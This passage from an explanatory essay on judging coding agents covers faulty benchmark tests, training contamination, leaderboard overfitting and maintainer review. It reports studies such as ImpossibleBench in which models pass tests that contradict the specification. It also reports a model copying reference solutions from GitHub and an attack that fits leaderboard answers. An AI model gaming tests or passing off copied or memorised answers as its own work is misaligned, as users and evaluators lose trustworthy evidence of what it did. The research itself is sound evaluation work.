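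These figures don't show what share of all 500 tasks is faulty, as *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents* (2026) also notes. A test that rejects correct programs makes models fail, so such tests will be unusually common among tasks that a model often failed. If the reviewers were right about all 82, at least 16% of the 500 tasks are faulty. The other 362 tasks, which the audit didn't cover, probably have fewer faults because o3 solved them regularly, but a model can also pass a faulty test by guessing or remembering what it requires.

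Aggarwal and Hu estimated how many tasks in the whole benchmark have tests that would reject some correct fixes. They gave two models, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, the text and tests of every task and asked whether every correct fix would pass if written by competent developers who had seen neither the tests nor the original fix. They flagged a task only if both models answered no, which happened for 117 of the 500 tasks (23%).

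The two models were first tested on tasks that people had already judged. They flagged 89% of the tasks with known faults of this kind and 4% of those known to be fine. Adjusting the 23% for these error rates would lower it by at most three points, but the known cases were clear-cut, and nobody has measured the method's accuracy on doubtful ones.

The flags also show how much OpenAI's selection mattered. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, but only 5% of the tasks that at least 90% of those agents solved.

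The models flagged four tasks that annotators had found fine, and one of them is a version of the running example. Its test requires a particular order for a deduplicated list, but the issue doesn't specify the order. Nearly all the top agents passed anyway because they chose the same order as the test's author. A strict test causes false failures only when some programmers would choose differently.

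To check the flags by running code, Aggarwal and Hu had Claude Opus 5.5 loosen the disputed requirements in the flagged tasks. They then regraded 2,186 patches from the top 30 agents. These patches had failed only the tests for the issue, and 1,331 of them (61%) now passed. The 61% is an upper bound on the share of correct patches among the failures, because a looser test also lets wrong patches through. For example, the loosened test for the pylint storage folder would accept a folder for temporary files, though nothing in the issue supports doing so. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed. Most of the patches that passed came from five tasks, and in four of the five, the patches the researchers inspected had missed a related case that the original test covered.

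A failure on a flagged task is weak evidence that a program is wrong. If all the patches that passed the looser tests were correct, the top 30 agents would each have solved 33 to 60 more tasks.

In February, OpenAI had recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer tasks and adds human-written requirements and interface descriptions to each issue. A few months later OpenAI audited that benchmark too. An automatic filter examined the instructions, the tests and models' attempts for all 731 public tasks and flagged 286. AI agents with access to each project's code then investigated the flagged tasks, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of the 731 tasks (27.4%) to be broken. Separately, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task, and by their labels 249 (34.1%) were broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted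 its recommendation.

| Audit | Tasks | Selection | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, February 2026 | 138 from SWE-bench Verified | o3 often failed them | 59.4% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 500, SWE-bench Verified | all | 23% |
| OpenAI, later audit | 731, SWE-bench Pro | all, after an automatic filter | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Aggarwal and Hu | 731, SWE-bench Pro | all | 35% |

The rows measure slightly different things. Aggarwal and Hu looked only for tests that require more than the text states, while OpenAI's later audit also counted misleading prompts and tests too weak to catch an incomplete fix. Weak tests, which cause false passes, were the main fault in 4.1% of all tasks according to the AI agents and 9.4% according to the engineers.

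Other benchmarks also contain underspecified tasks. Wu and colleagues cite an inspection which found that 10% of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite lacked information a solver needed, such as exact names. *TestJack* uses the rule of thumb that an unstated requirement is the prompt's fault if most models miss it. By that rule, 29 of the 113 DeepSWE tasks (25.7%) have underspecified prompts.

### A pass that the text cannot explain

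By the time of OpenAI's later audit, the best score on SWE-bench Pro was 80.3%, but 23% to 25% of the tasks, depending on whose labels one uses, had faults other than weak tests. Even if the best model solved all the remaining tasks, it must also have passed some whose descriptions omitted or misstated something the tests require.

When the text doesn't determine what the tests require, a program that passes must owe the missing detail to something else. Aggarwal and Hu list three possibilities: the model guessed the detail, inferred it from the surrounding code, or remembered it from training. Suppose that a model which remembers the detail always passes. Let c be the probability that it remembers, and g the probability that it would otherwise hit on the detail through luck or inference. Then

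P(remembered | pass) = c / (c + (1 − c) × g)

If c, the probability of memory before the test, is 0.1 and one programmer in fifty would choose the name the test requires, a pass raises that probability to 0.85. If four in five would choose it, a pass raises the probability only to 0.12. A pass is therefore strong evidence of memory only when the detail is hard to guess. Auditors who ask how other competent programmers would write the fix are in effect estimating g, the probability of guessing the detail.

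OpenAI noticed this pattern in GPT-5.2, which solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. In one of them, from the web framework Django, the tests require a new parameter called edit_only, which the task text doesn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, GPT-5.2 mentioned an edit_only parameter "maybe added around 4.1 or 4.2" and noted that the code it was working on might be older. Django's developers did add the parameter in version 4.1. The code predated the parameter, so the information must have come from training. The patch did what Django's developers eventually decided on, and a Django user would have no complaint about it, but the pass is poor evidence that GPT-5.2 could have worked out the feature from the request.

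*Contamination* is a model's earlier exposure, usually in training, to a benchmark's tasks, tests or solutions. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three other models about every task in SWE-bench Verified, trying different approaches over 15 turns. All three reproduced the original fix or exact wording from the task description for some tasks. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced the changed pattern for checking usernames and the line numbers where it belonged. GPT-5 had the answers while questioning the models, so it could have given some away. A separate model checked the strongest cases for such leaks, and people then reviewed them. OpenAI did not publish how many tasks each model had memorized.

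In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested four models, including GPT-5.1, for earlier exposure to the tasks. They gave each model the issue piece by piece, without the code, while human experts checked its answers for details it had not yet been given. Each model showed clear signs of earlier exposure on more than 65% of the tasks, and on more than 18% it could recall parts of the patch or the tests.

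The same researchers then disguised the projects by rewording the issues, renaming files and functions, and reordering and rewriting code without changing what it did. The models' success rates on SWE-bench Verified fell by 6.0 to 14.4 percentage points. On tasks created after the models' release, the same disguise made the models work longer but did not lower their success rates. The disguise alone therefore does not explain the fall, and familiarity with the originals is the likelier cause. That familiarity may be with the projects rather than with particular fixes, since a human programmer who had worked on Django for years would also slow down if someone renamed everything in it.

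Memorization may matter most on hard tasks. When *BenchChecker* (2026) excluded tasks it identified as contaminated, the scores of the top ten submissions on SWE-bench Verified fell by up to 11.8% in relative terms. On tasks that would take human developers one to four hours, all ten scores fell by more than 20%. Tests also go beyond the task text most often on long tasks. Aggarwal and Hu flagged 58% of the tasks estimated to take over an hour and 13% of those estimated to take under fifteen minutes.

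Comparing a passing patch with the original fix can miss contamination in cases like `edit_only`. *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark that includes refactoring and test-writing tasks, found little similarity between passing solutions and the reference ones, which is evidence against word-for-word recall. But a model that remembered a single parameter name and wrote the rest itself would also produce a patch with little similarity to the reference.

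### When the tests contradict the text

A program can satisfy both the specification and a test that adds a requirement to it. In ImpossibleBench, which Zhong and colleagues released in October 2025, no program can satisfy both the specification and the tests. The researchers had a model alter the tests of 349 tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 103 short problems from LiveCodeBench. In the "one-off" version, one expected value is wrong. In the "conflicting" version, an added check contradicts an existing one. The researchers discarded an altered SWE-bench task if the original fix, or a patch that changed nothing, could pass it. They let agents see the tests but told them to put the specification first, so a pass meant that the agent had violated the specification.

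GPT-5, the strongest model in the study, passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off short problems. Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50% of the conflicting SWE-bench tasks and o3 passed 49%. More capable models generally had higher pass rates, although newer Claude models had lower ones than Claude Sonnet 3.7.

All these figures come from tests with strict instructions, like those described earlier that almost eliminated GPT-5's false passes on short problems. On the same problems, strict instructions lowered o3's false-pass rate from over 85% to 33%. They had less effect on the larger tasks, where GPT-5's rate was 54% with strict instructions and 66% with looser ones. Letting models end the task and ask for a person helped more on the larger tasks, cutting GPT-5's rate from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, but it did much less for Claude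 Opus 4.1.

Hiding the tests brought violation rates close to zero, because nothing in the specification leads to the altered answer. It also lowered scores on the original tasks. Letting models read the tests but not change them restored those scores, but reduced violations less than hiding the tests did.

Later work found faults in the altered tasks themselves. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) excluded 54 of 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks because their altered test files were broken, for example because they did not compile. If no agent passed any of those, GPT-5's 76% would be about 90% of the remaining tasks. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) classified 349 altered SWE-bench tasks and found that in 51 of them the altered check tests behavior that the issue never specifies. In one, the issue is about joining matrices, but the altered check expects a wrong result from multiplying them,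 so a program that passes gets the multiplication wrong without contradicting the issue.

Newer models vary widely in how often they break the rules to pass a faulty test. Ozer and Nti (2026), in *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, wrote 20 small Python tasks in which four tests agreed with the specification and one contradicted it. Each of seven models made 120 attempts in September and October 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 never broke the rules to get a pass, and they reported the faulty test in 238 of their 240 attempts. The rule-breaking rates for the others were 65% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 69% for both Qwen3.7-Plus and Kimi K3, 86% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 100% for Gemini 3.6 Flash. Biyani and Dvijotham report a rate of 81% for GPT-5.6 Sol in another experiment with altered SWE-bench tasks.

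Ozer and Nti told their agents to implement the function according to the specification, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Most of the models resolved this conflict in favor of the tests. When the researchers added a short statement that the specification takes priority and that reporting a conflict is acceptable, none of the seven models broke the rules in 280 further attempts. The original instructions were therefore ill-defined too. The tasks are tiny, though, and the strict wording in ImpossibleBench worked much less well on large ones, so a user can't assume that one sentence will be enough in a real project.

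A user can also look for the conflict before any agent starts. Biyani and Dvijotham's system translates the task description into a formal specification without seeing the tests, translates the tests separately, and uses the proof checker Lean to establish whether any program could satisfy both. Depending on the model that did the translation, it detected 57% to 73% of the planted conflicts and wrongly reported a conflict in 3% to 12% of unaltered tasks. It detected nine of 22 real cases from GitHub in which programmers had discovered that a test was wrong. The proof applies to the translations, so it holds for the original task only if they are faithful. A manual check of 60 proofs found that the translations were faithful in 52 of them.

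### Repairing the text and having someone try it

*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, October 2026) presents a repaired version of the benchmark that OpenAI had stopped recommending. It defines a task as valid if every solution that satisfies the instructions passes the tests and every other solution fails. Of the 731 public tasks, 480 did not meet that standard. The team repaired 391 of them and discarded 89.

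| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded | Effect on grading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | correct programs fail |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | correct programs fail |
| Instructions give away the solution or tests | 18 | 4 | the task becomes easier |
| Tests too weak or checking incidental details | 1 | 33 | incomplete programs can pass |
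| Faulty grading setup | 228 | 19 | the score may not depend on the program |
| Other | 15 | 6 | varies |

About half of the 480 defective tasks, which make up 66% of the benchmark, had a problem in the grading setup, such as a script that ran far more tests than it needed, rather than in the specification. Unstated requirements and contradictions together affected 156 tasks, or 21% of the benchmark. This is less than the share Aggarwal and Hu flagged in the same benchmark, partly because Dan and colleagues count each task only once, under its main defect.

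The engineers' rule was that if the reference solution adds a behavior and a hidden test checks it, the instructions must state the behavior but not how the reference solution achieves it. Most repairs were therefore short additions. One task asks for a scan of the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, agents followed the instructions and used the name of its folder, Sample.app, but the test expected "Sample". No system had solved this task. After the engineers added an instruction to remove the ".app" ending, all five systems they checked solved it.

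The engineers did not change tests to fit the instructions. If a test depended on incidental details of the reference solution, stating the requirement would have given the solution away, so they discarded the task. *Longtail-SWE* (2026) instead loosened the tests for a task about accepting a new type of input. Three patches by Claude Opus 5.5 accepted that input as requested but failed the original tests because they converted the data differently from the reference solution. All three passed the repaired tests.

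Both remedies have drawbacks. A looser test may accept wrong programs, as the pylint folder example showed. More explicit instructions change the task, as Wu and colleagues point out, because the model works from a curated specification instead of what a user wrote. Real users mostly supply uncurated text, so a score on curated instructions doesn't show how well the model handles their requests.

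To check a repair, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution wrote a program from the edited instructions alone. The edit went into the benchmark only if that program passed the hidden tests. Twenty-three engineers carried out the review, each working in a programming language they use professionally. According to the paper's abstract, this check covered every revised instruction, but the paper's account of the final review, which produced 116 of the instruction edits, does not mention it.

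*Blind re-implementation* tests whether the text is adequate by having someone write a program from it without seeing the gold patch or its tests. If that program passes, the text, together with the existing code and ordinary professional knowledge, can lead to a passing program. The gold patch's success on its own tests does not show this. The SymPy task would almost certainly fail this check, because an engineer who read about one missing solution would not add support for composite moduli.

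One success doesn't show that every competent engineer would succeed. A text from which only half of them would pass the tests still has an even chance of passing the check. At the usual 95% level of confidence, a single success rules out only texts from which fewer than 5% would pass. If a fraction q of competent engineers would pass, the chance that k independent engineers all succeed is qᵏ, so five successes would rule out a q of one half, and ruling out a q of 0.9 would take 29.

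The task "Return the unique elements in a list" could pass this check even with a hidden test that requires [3, 1] for [3, 1, 3], because the second engineer might keep the original order by habit. A program that sorts its output would also meet the specification, but it would fail the test. Engineers who share training and conventions will often make the same unstated choice, so their successes are not fully independent.

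Aggarwal and Hu ask whether every correct fix would pass, a useful complement to re-implementation, which shows only whether at least one does. A person or model looking for a reasonable fix that fails can find the gap in the unique-elements task without waiting for an engineer who happens to sort. But the fix they imagine may be unreasonable or may not work in the real project. Re-implementation avoids that problem because it produces a program that runs.

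When a second engineer's program fails the tests, the cause may be the specification or an ordinary mistake, so someone has to read the program to find out which. Even a successful re-implementation doesn't show whether wrong programs would also pass. Rajan, as described earlier, found incorrect patches that passed the repaired benchmark's tests.

Models can serve as additional readers, and they are cheaper than engineers. On the repaired benchmark, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of the 642 tasks, and each task was solved by at least one model. Dan and colleagues take this as independent confirmation that every task is solvable. It is weaker evidence that the text is adequate, because the original fixes were public before the companies trained these models. The team had also found that one frontier model with open internet access copied reference solutions from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved,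 and that it still solved only 237 of those once the team blocked the site. The repaired benchmark cuts off the internet during the work, but it can't stop a model from using solutions it remembers from training.

Comparing results before and after a repair partly avoids this problem. Of the 27 tasks with repaired instructions, 18 had not been solved by any system before the repair, and all the frontier systems now solve 15 of those 18. When the same model fails with the old text and passes with the new text, the added sentence is the most likely explanation, because the model's memory has not changed.

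## Held-out tasks and benchmark scores

A hidden test can show that one program works on one more input, but someone choosing a coding model wants to know how often its programs will work on new tasks. Developers estimate this from held-out tasks, which they kept out of training and tuning.

In the running example, the adjacent-only program fails a hidden test on [3, 1, 3], but one failure is little evidence of how often the model makes such mistakes. A score of 80% on 500 other tasks is much better evidence of that, though it doesn't show whether this program leaves a 3 in the list twice. In terms of Bayes' rule, held-out tasks help estimate the odds that a program is correct before it is tested, and hidden test results change those odds.

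Holding out tasks and hiding tests are separate safeguards. A model that has never seen a task can still write a lookup table if it can read the tests, and hiding the tests doesn't stop it from reproducing a solution it remembers.

### How much 500 tasks can show

Suppose someone draws n tasks independently at random from the kind of task that interests them, and runs a fixed model on each. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the score is likely to be from the model's true pass rate:

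P(the score is off by ε or more) ≤ 2 × exp(−2nε²)

For 500 tasks, the right-hand side is 5% when ε is about 0.061, so the score is within about 6 points of the true rate at 95% confidence, whatever the true rate is. For a pass rate near 80%, a more exact calculation gives a margin of about 3.5 points. Either way, halving the error takes four times as many tasks.

Published error figures often leave out the uncertainty that comes from the choice of tasks. In February 2026 the leaderboard of SWE-rebench (2026), a benchmark that keeps adding recent tasks, had 57 tasks. Claude Opus 4.6 came first with 65.3%, and the system in twentieth place scored 58.0%. The error listed beside the leading score, 0.66 points, measures how much the average varies when the model repeats the same tasks. With a different 57 tasks, the score could easily move by 12 points. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable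 Coding Agents*, recommends comparing two models task by task on the same set, which reduces the uncertainty about which is better.

The inequality also assumes that tasks are independent, but SWE-bench's tasks come from only 12 projects, and a model that solves one Django task is more likely to solve the others. The "fixed model" must also include the software around the model. When Dan and colleagues ran the model Inkling on their 642 repaired tasks with three agent programs, it scored 84.1%, 89.9% and 91.6%.

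### From a score to the share of correct programs

Even an exact pass rate is not the share of correct programs. Let c be the share of the model's programs that are correct, r the false-failure rate among correct programs, and f the false-pass rate among incorrect ones. Then

pass rate = c(1 − r) + (1 − c)f

and therefore

c = (pass rate − f) / (1 − r − f)

The table assumes a score of 80% and r = 0.05.

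| False-pass rate f | Share of programs that are correct | Share of passing programs that are wrong | Error in the share correct if the score is off by 6 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 82% | 2% | 7 points |
| 0.2 | 80% | 5% | 8 points |
| 0.4 | 73% | 14% | 11 points |
| 0.6 | 57% | 32% | 17 points |

Adding tasks reduces sampling error but not errors in scoring. With a million tasks, the last column would be negligible and the second column would stay the same. A high false-pass rate also magnifies whatever sampling error remains.

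Audits seldom measure f. They more often measure w, the share of passing programs that are wrong, which Wang and colleagues put at about 11% for three agents on SWE-bench Verified. In that case

c = pass rate × (1 − w) / (1 − r)

and a score of 80% with r = 0.05 means that about 75% of the programs are correct.

If two models have the same pass rate for correct programs (r) and the same pass rate for incorrect ones (f), the model with the higher score also writes more correct programs, as long as r is greater than f. The ranking can then be right even if every score differs from the model's actual share of correct programs. But f depends on the model. A model that scores 80% with f = 0.6 is correct 57% of the time, while one that scores 76% with f = 0.1 is correct 78% of the time.

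A score can also rule out some error rates, because it is a weighted average of 1 − r and f and must lie between them. The best system on Dan and colleagues' repaired tasks passed 99.4%, so r on those tasks can't be 0.05 unless nearly every incorrect program passes too.

### Choosing models by their scores

Hoeffding's inequality applies to a model chosen without looking at its score. If developers settle on 100 models before testing any of them, the limit on the error for the worst-estimated one on 500 tasks is about 9 points, and for 1,000 models it is about 10. The limit grows slowly because the list was complete before anyone saw a result. In practice, developers see a score, change something and test again. Allouah and Duchi (2026), in *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, point out that the usual guarantee then fails even if the test set stays secret and no example has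 leaked into training.

Scores alone can reveal information about a test set's answers. As an extreme case, suppose a benchmark has 500 yes-or-no questions, and someone submits 1,000 lists of random answers. By luck, nearly half of the lists will score above 50%. If the guesser combines those lists by taking the majority answer to each question, the result will score about 79% on the benchmark. On new questions it would score 50%. The students in Smith and colleagues' study used a count of passes to fit their programs to an unseen test suite in much the same way.

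In 2015 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout* to prevent this. The system compares a result on the training data with the same result on the hidden data. If the two differ by less than a threshold, it returns only the training result. Otherwise, it returns the hidden result with random noise added. This limits how much the developer can learn about the hidden data.

Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt's *Ladder*, also from 2015, is a leaderboard rule that publishes a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a clear margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Most of the 1,000 random lists would not set a new record, so the guesser would learn almost nothing from them.

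Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, tried a stricter version on AI agents doing machine-learning research. After each submission, the agent learned only whether the new model beat its best so far. Across eight datasets, these agents did as well as or better than agents that saw full scores. With 5,000 validation examples, at most 50 submissions and at most seven improvements, the guaranteed error bound was 2.4 points for the first model and 4.7 for the seventh. The same formula gives about 15 points for the seventh model on a benchmark of 500 tasks, so the guarantee is weak at the size of most coding benchmarks.

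### What happened to ImageNet

The best-known check on this worry comes from image recognition. Researchers had tuned their models to ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, for most of a decade. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues built a new test set, following the original collection process as closely as they could. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and attributes most of the drop to differences between the old and new images, not to overfitting. The ranking of the models stayed largely the same. A separate study of more than a hundred competitions on the website Kaggle found little severe overfitting.

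One explanation, from Blum and Hardt, is that researchers mostly respond to clear improvements on the best result, so they behave roughly as if a Ladder were in place. Bertran and colleagues tested another explanation, that successful methods can be described in a few words and so have little room to fit the quirks of a test set. They had an agent search for a good model, compressed its method into a prompt of 32 tokens (roughly, words), and gave this to a fresh agent that could not use the validation data. The fresh agent largely matched the original. When the researchers gave agents the validation data and told them to maximise the score at all costs, their validation scores were more than 10% better than their scores on fresh data at 38 of 102 checkpoints. Those gains disappeared when a fresh agent worked from the short prompt.

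Both explanations may be weaker for language models. Their leaderboards often report many scores, for different tasks, languages or costs, and a model can set a record on one combination without being best overall. Allouah and Duchi prove that the test set needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of submissions when the number of criteria is fixed, but with the square root of the number of submissions once the number of criteria grows with that logarithm.

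They also attacked copies of four language-model leaderboards with random routers, which send each question to one of two models. The attacker combined the routers by majority vote, much like the guesser above. When the leaderboard revealed only new overall records, the attacker finished first on the reused questions but not on held-back ones in 49% of trials on average. When it revealed the scores on each task for every router that no earlier submission had beaten on every task, this happened in 95% of trials. The attack used thousands of submissions, and Allouah and Duchi leave open how often ordinary development does similar damage.

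### Language models that have seen the questions

The ImageNet results are reassuring about repeatedly using benchmark scores to guide development, but a language model may also have been trained on the benchmark itself. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (November 2026) looked for this in several ways, including running two recent models on 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and on versions from MaxxBench, which changes the requirements or starting code and updates the tests to match. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash fell from 75.8% to 62.5%, and Kimi K3.1 Pro from 83.8% to 68.0%. Some of the drop could be because the changes made the tasks harder.

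The paper also examined Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line work. An automatic judge found that Kimi K3.1 Pro stated rules that appear only in the hidden tests on 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for its predecessor. One task asks for a four-part harmony in the style of Bach. When asked to list its instructions, the model gave the four vocal ranges that the hidden tests check, but it may have learned these ranges from music textbooks, which give standard ranges for each voice. Stronger evidence comes from an earlier audit, which the paper partly replicates. Schaeffer and Räuker edited a task to contradict one of the hidden rules, and the model kept following the old rule.

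The clearest cases involve base models, which developers have not yet trained to follow instructions. After answering one HumanEval exercise, Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out the next four, with their reference solutions and a spelling mistake from the original. Over many such runs it reproduced 96% of the exercises. Its average score on 20 benchmarks was 85.2%, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.6%, the lowest, when the researchers counted every reproduced example as a failure.

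The adjusted figure does not estimate the model's ability, since a model may be able to solve an exercise it has also memorised. On HumanEval, the adjustment lowers ERNIE's score from 100% to 3.7%, which is surely too low. The original ranking is no longer trustworthy either, because contamination affects some models far more than others. Reuse of ImageNet, by contrast, mostly preserved the order of models.

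### Freshly collected tasks

Tasks created after a model was trained avoid both problems, at least for a while. *SWE-bench Goes Live!* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2025) introduced SWE-bench-Live, which started with 1,319 tasks from issues posted since January 2024 in 93 Python projects. An AI agent sets up each project so that its tests run, which makes regular additions practical. *SWE-rebench* (Badertdinov, Golubev and colleagues, 2025) also collects tasks automatically, and its leaderboard marks any result that includes tasks older than the model.

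Scores on the fresh tasks were much lower. With the same settings, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 43.2% of SWE-bench Verified and 19.3% of SWE-bench-Live. The March 2025 version of DeepSeek-V3 solved 39.7% of SWE-bench Verified and 21.3% of SWE-rebench's tasks from March and April 2025. Zhang and colleagues suggest that models may be overfitted to SWE-bench.

Their data support this only weakly. The agent solved 23.0% of new tasks from projects that SWE-bench had used and 18.9% of tasks from other projects, but the smaller group had only 216 tasks, so the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −2 to 10 percentage points. Its success rate was also roughly level across issues from early 2024 to early 2025. If exposure in training had helped much, the agent should have done better on the older issues, though a model may retain little about an obscure issue.

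SWE-bench Verified is older than the fresh sets, and people screened it for clear descriptions and fair tests, whereas software built the fresh sets. Badertdinov and colleagues acknowledge that some of their tasks may be badly described or impossible to solve from the issue alone. Such faults are unlikely to explain the whole gap, so harder tasks or earlier exposure probably account for some of it. If no wrong program ever passed and the agent wrote the same share of correct programs on both benchmarks, the tests on SWE-bench-Live would have to reject 58% of the correct programs, compared with 5% on SWE-bench Verified.

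Jarmak gives three conditions for a score to support a claim about capability. The benchmark has to match the work the user has in mind, the solution must not depend on earlier exposure, and the oracle has to reject incorrect programs. Collecting new tasks addresses exposure but does not improve the oracle, which must also accept correct programs.

Both pipelines build and check their tasks much as SWE-bench does, taking the text from an issue and the tests from the pull request that resolved it. The pylint task that required a function called get_annotation would pass their checks no matter how recent it was. In the formula, r and f depend on how people wrote the issue and the tests, not on the task's date.

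*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich et al., 2026) reports that some tests in its own collection of 32,079 tasks require unstated names. Its pipeline asks three models to judge each issue and keeps only the issues that all three find clear enough. On issues that people had labeled, one judge with the chosen prompt had a recall of 0.10, so it apparently caught one unclear issue in ten. Three judges will catch more unclear issues than one, but probably not most of them.

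One of the same three models then labels the surviving tasks for remaining faults, including unstated names, tests tied to unrelated code and reliance on outside web pages. In a sample, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 22% of the clean tasks and 6% of the flagged ones on a single attempt, and GPT-5.2 solved 14% and 4%. Some flagged tasks may be harder, but a developer who trained on all of them would penalise some correct programs.

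Since February 2026, some SWE-rebench tasks have given agents the names and signatures of functions that the tests call directly. This prevents failures caused by a wrong name, but not those caused by unstated behavior. DeepSWE doesn't take its tasks from pull requests. According to Epoch AI, its 113 tasks are original, and each has a hand-written checker that examines what the program does instead of how it is written. *TestJack* still judged about a quarter of the human-written task descriptions underspecified. The tasks are also public now, and DeepSeek and Kimi lost 13 to 16 points on them when MaxxBench changed the details.

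## Human review, clarifying questions and formal proof

Passing tests can still leave open how a program handles untested inputs, whether it follows the interpretation of the task that the requester intended, and whether other programmers would find the code acceptable. A competent reviewer can often tell from the code how it will handle untested inputs and whether it is fit to use. The requester can settle which interpretation is right by answering a question. A formal proof covers every input, but it only shows that the program satisfies a precise statement, which someone must write first.

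### How often maintainers accept a passing patch

In March 2026 METR, a research organisation that measures what AI models can do, reported how often project maintainers would merge patches that had passed the tests of SWE-bench Verified. Two maintainers of the machine-learning library scikit-learn, one of the documentation tool Sphinx and one of pytest reviewed 296 AI-written patches for 95 of the 500 tasks. The patches came from five models, the oldest Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, as they normally would, and METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written a patch. They accepted each patch or requested changes, and gave a main reason for each request.

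They also reviewed 47 gold patches, which their projects had already merged, and accepted 68% of them. METR therefore divided every merge rate by 0.68, so a model whose patches the maintainers would merge on 34% of tasks scores 50%. Merge rates were on average 24.2 points below the test scores after this adjustment (standard error 2.7) and 34.9 points below them before it.

A request for changes doesn't always mean that a patch behaves wrongly. The maintainers could object that a patch failed to resolve the issue or contained a bug, that it broke other code, or that its quality was poor, for example because it was verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Patches that drew either of the first two objections are false passes, because those objections are about behavior. A patch with poor code quality may still be correct on every input.

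The mix of reasons differed between models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing patches had faults in their core behavior. Claude Opus 4 barely improved on 3.7 Sonnet's merge rate, but many of its patches fell short only on code quality instead of failing the tests. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than Anthropic's models by this standard. The 24 points therefore don't estimate how many programs were wrong. Counting only faulty behavior, the PatchDiff study found that about 11% of passing patches were wrong, so both results can be right.

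Small objections don't explain the whole gap either. The maintainers also estimated how close each patch was to something they would merge. When METR counted every patch that was at least 80% of the way there as a pass, the models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

METR lists several limits of its study. Later models may do better. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human contributor would normally revise a patch after a reviewer's comments. METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the remaining problems. The maintainers reviewed patches for old issues without their projects' automatic checks, and they may have recognised some gold patches. The study found that merge rates rose more slowly than test scores across successive models, but METR calls that evidence weak.

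The adjusted gap was 18 points for scikit-learn, 23 for Sphinx and 43 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so nobody can tell whether pytest's patches were worse or its reviewer was stricter.

METR also assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests. It checked this on 31 such patches for 27 issues and found one issue on which the tests had rejected a valid patch. The sample was small and not random, so the true rate could be as high as 19%. Aggarwal and Hu found that 23% of the benchmark's tasks have overly strict tests, which is a reason to suspect that the true rate is higher than one in 27.

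### What the rejected gold patches show about review

The maintainers rejected 15 of 47 gold patches, which their own projects had previously merged. Some of those patches may have been poor choices at the time. Standards may also have changed, and reviewers have less information when they see an old patch without the original discussion. Most of the rejections were probably over minor problems, because the maintainers rated about 85% of the gold patches as at least 80% of the way to a merge.

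Competent reviewers therefore disagree a good deal about the last part of the work. If all 47 gold patches were acceptable, reviewers wrongly rejected 32% of them, which would be a high false-failure rate for a test suite. A rejection is then only moderate evidence against a patch. Acceptance could still be strong evidence that a patch is good if reviewers rarely accept bad ones, but METR did not measure how often that happens.

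Dividing by 0.68 ignores that possibility. METR's figures imply that the maintainers accepted about 37.5% of the AI patches that had passed the tests. Let b be the share of unacceptable patches that they would accept by mistake. Then

share of passing patches that are acceptable = (0.375 − b) / (0.68 − b)

If b is zero, 55% of the passing patches are acceptable, which is METR's "roughly half". The share falls to 47% if b is 0.1 and to 36% if b is 0.2. The baseline is also uncertain, since 32 acceptances out of 47 are compatible with a true rate anywhere from 54% to 80%. At those extremes, METR's gap would be about 17 or 30 points instead of 24. Review does find faults that the tests missed, and a gap of some size seems real.

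In the running example, a reviewer would quickly reject the lookup program and, after a little thought, the adjacent-only program, even without a test on [3, 1, 3]. But a reviewer who doesn't know which order the requester wanted would accept both the order-keeping and the sorting program.

Models can do some of this review. Tambon and Papadakis (2026), in *Inferring Code Correctness from Specification*, had a model generate inputs from the task text, ran the program on them, and asked the model whether each output agreed with the text. The model was not given the code, because faulty code can bias its judgment. In a task about a coin game, a model given the code accepted "Bob" as the winner on an input where the rules make Alice win. The same model identified the contradiction when it was not given the code. With three small open models, hiding the code improved a standard measure of how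 well the verdicts matched the truth by up to 39% in relative terms. The verdict still depends on the task text, so this method can't detect a requirement that the text omits.

### Asking about the order

The person who wants the unique elements decides their order, and one question can settle it: should [3, 1, 3] give [3, 1], [1, 3], or either? If the answer is [1, 3], the order-keeping program is no longer admissible, and the test author can add a test that rejects it. If either is acceptable, a fair test has to accept both outputs.

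The answer to a clarifying question can help more than a better test suite. In the earlier example with two equally likely readings, a passing program matched the user's reading with a probability of 0.39, and even a perfect suite could not raise this above 0.5. If the user answers the question before anyone writes the program or the tests, and 60% of the model's programs are correct under that reading, the probability after a pass is 0.88. The answer still leaves other points open, such as whether the program may change the user's original list.

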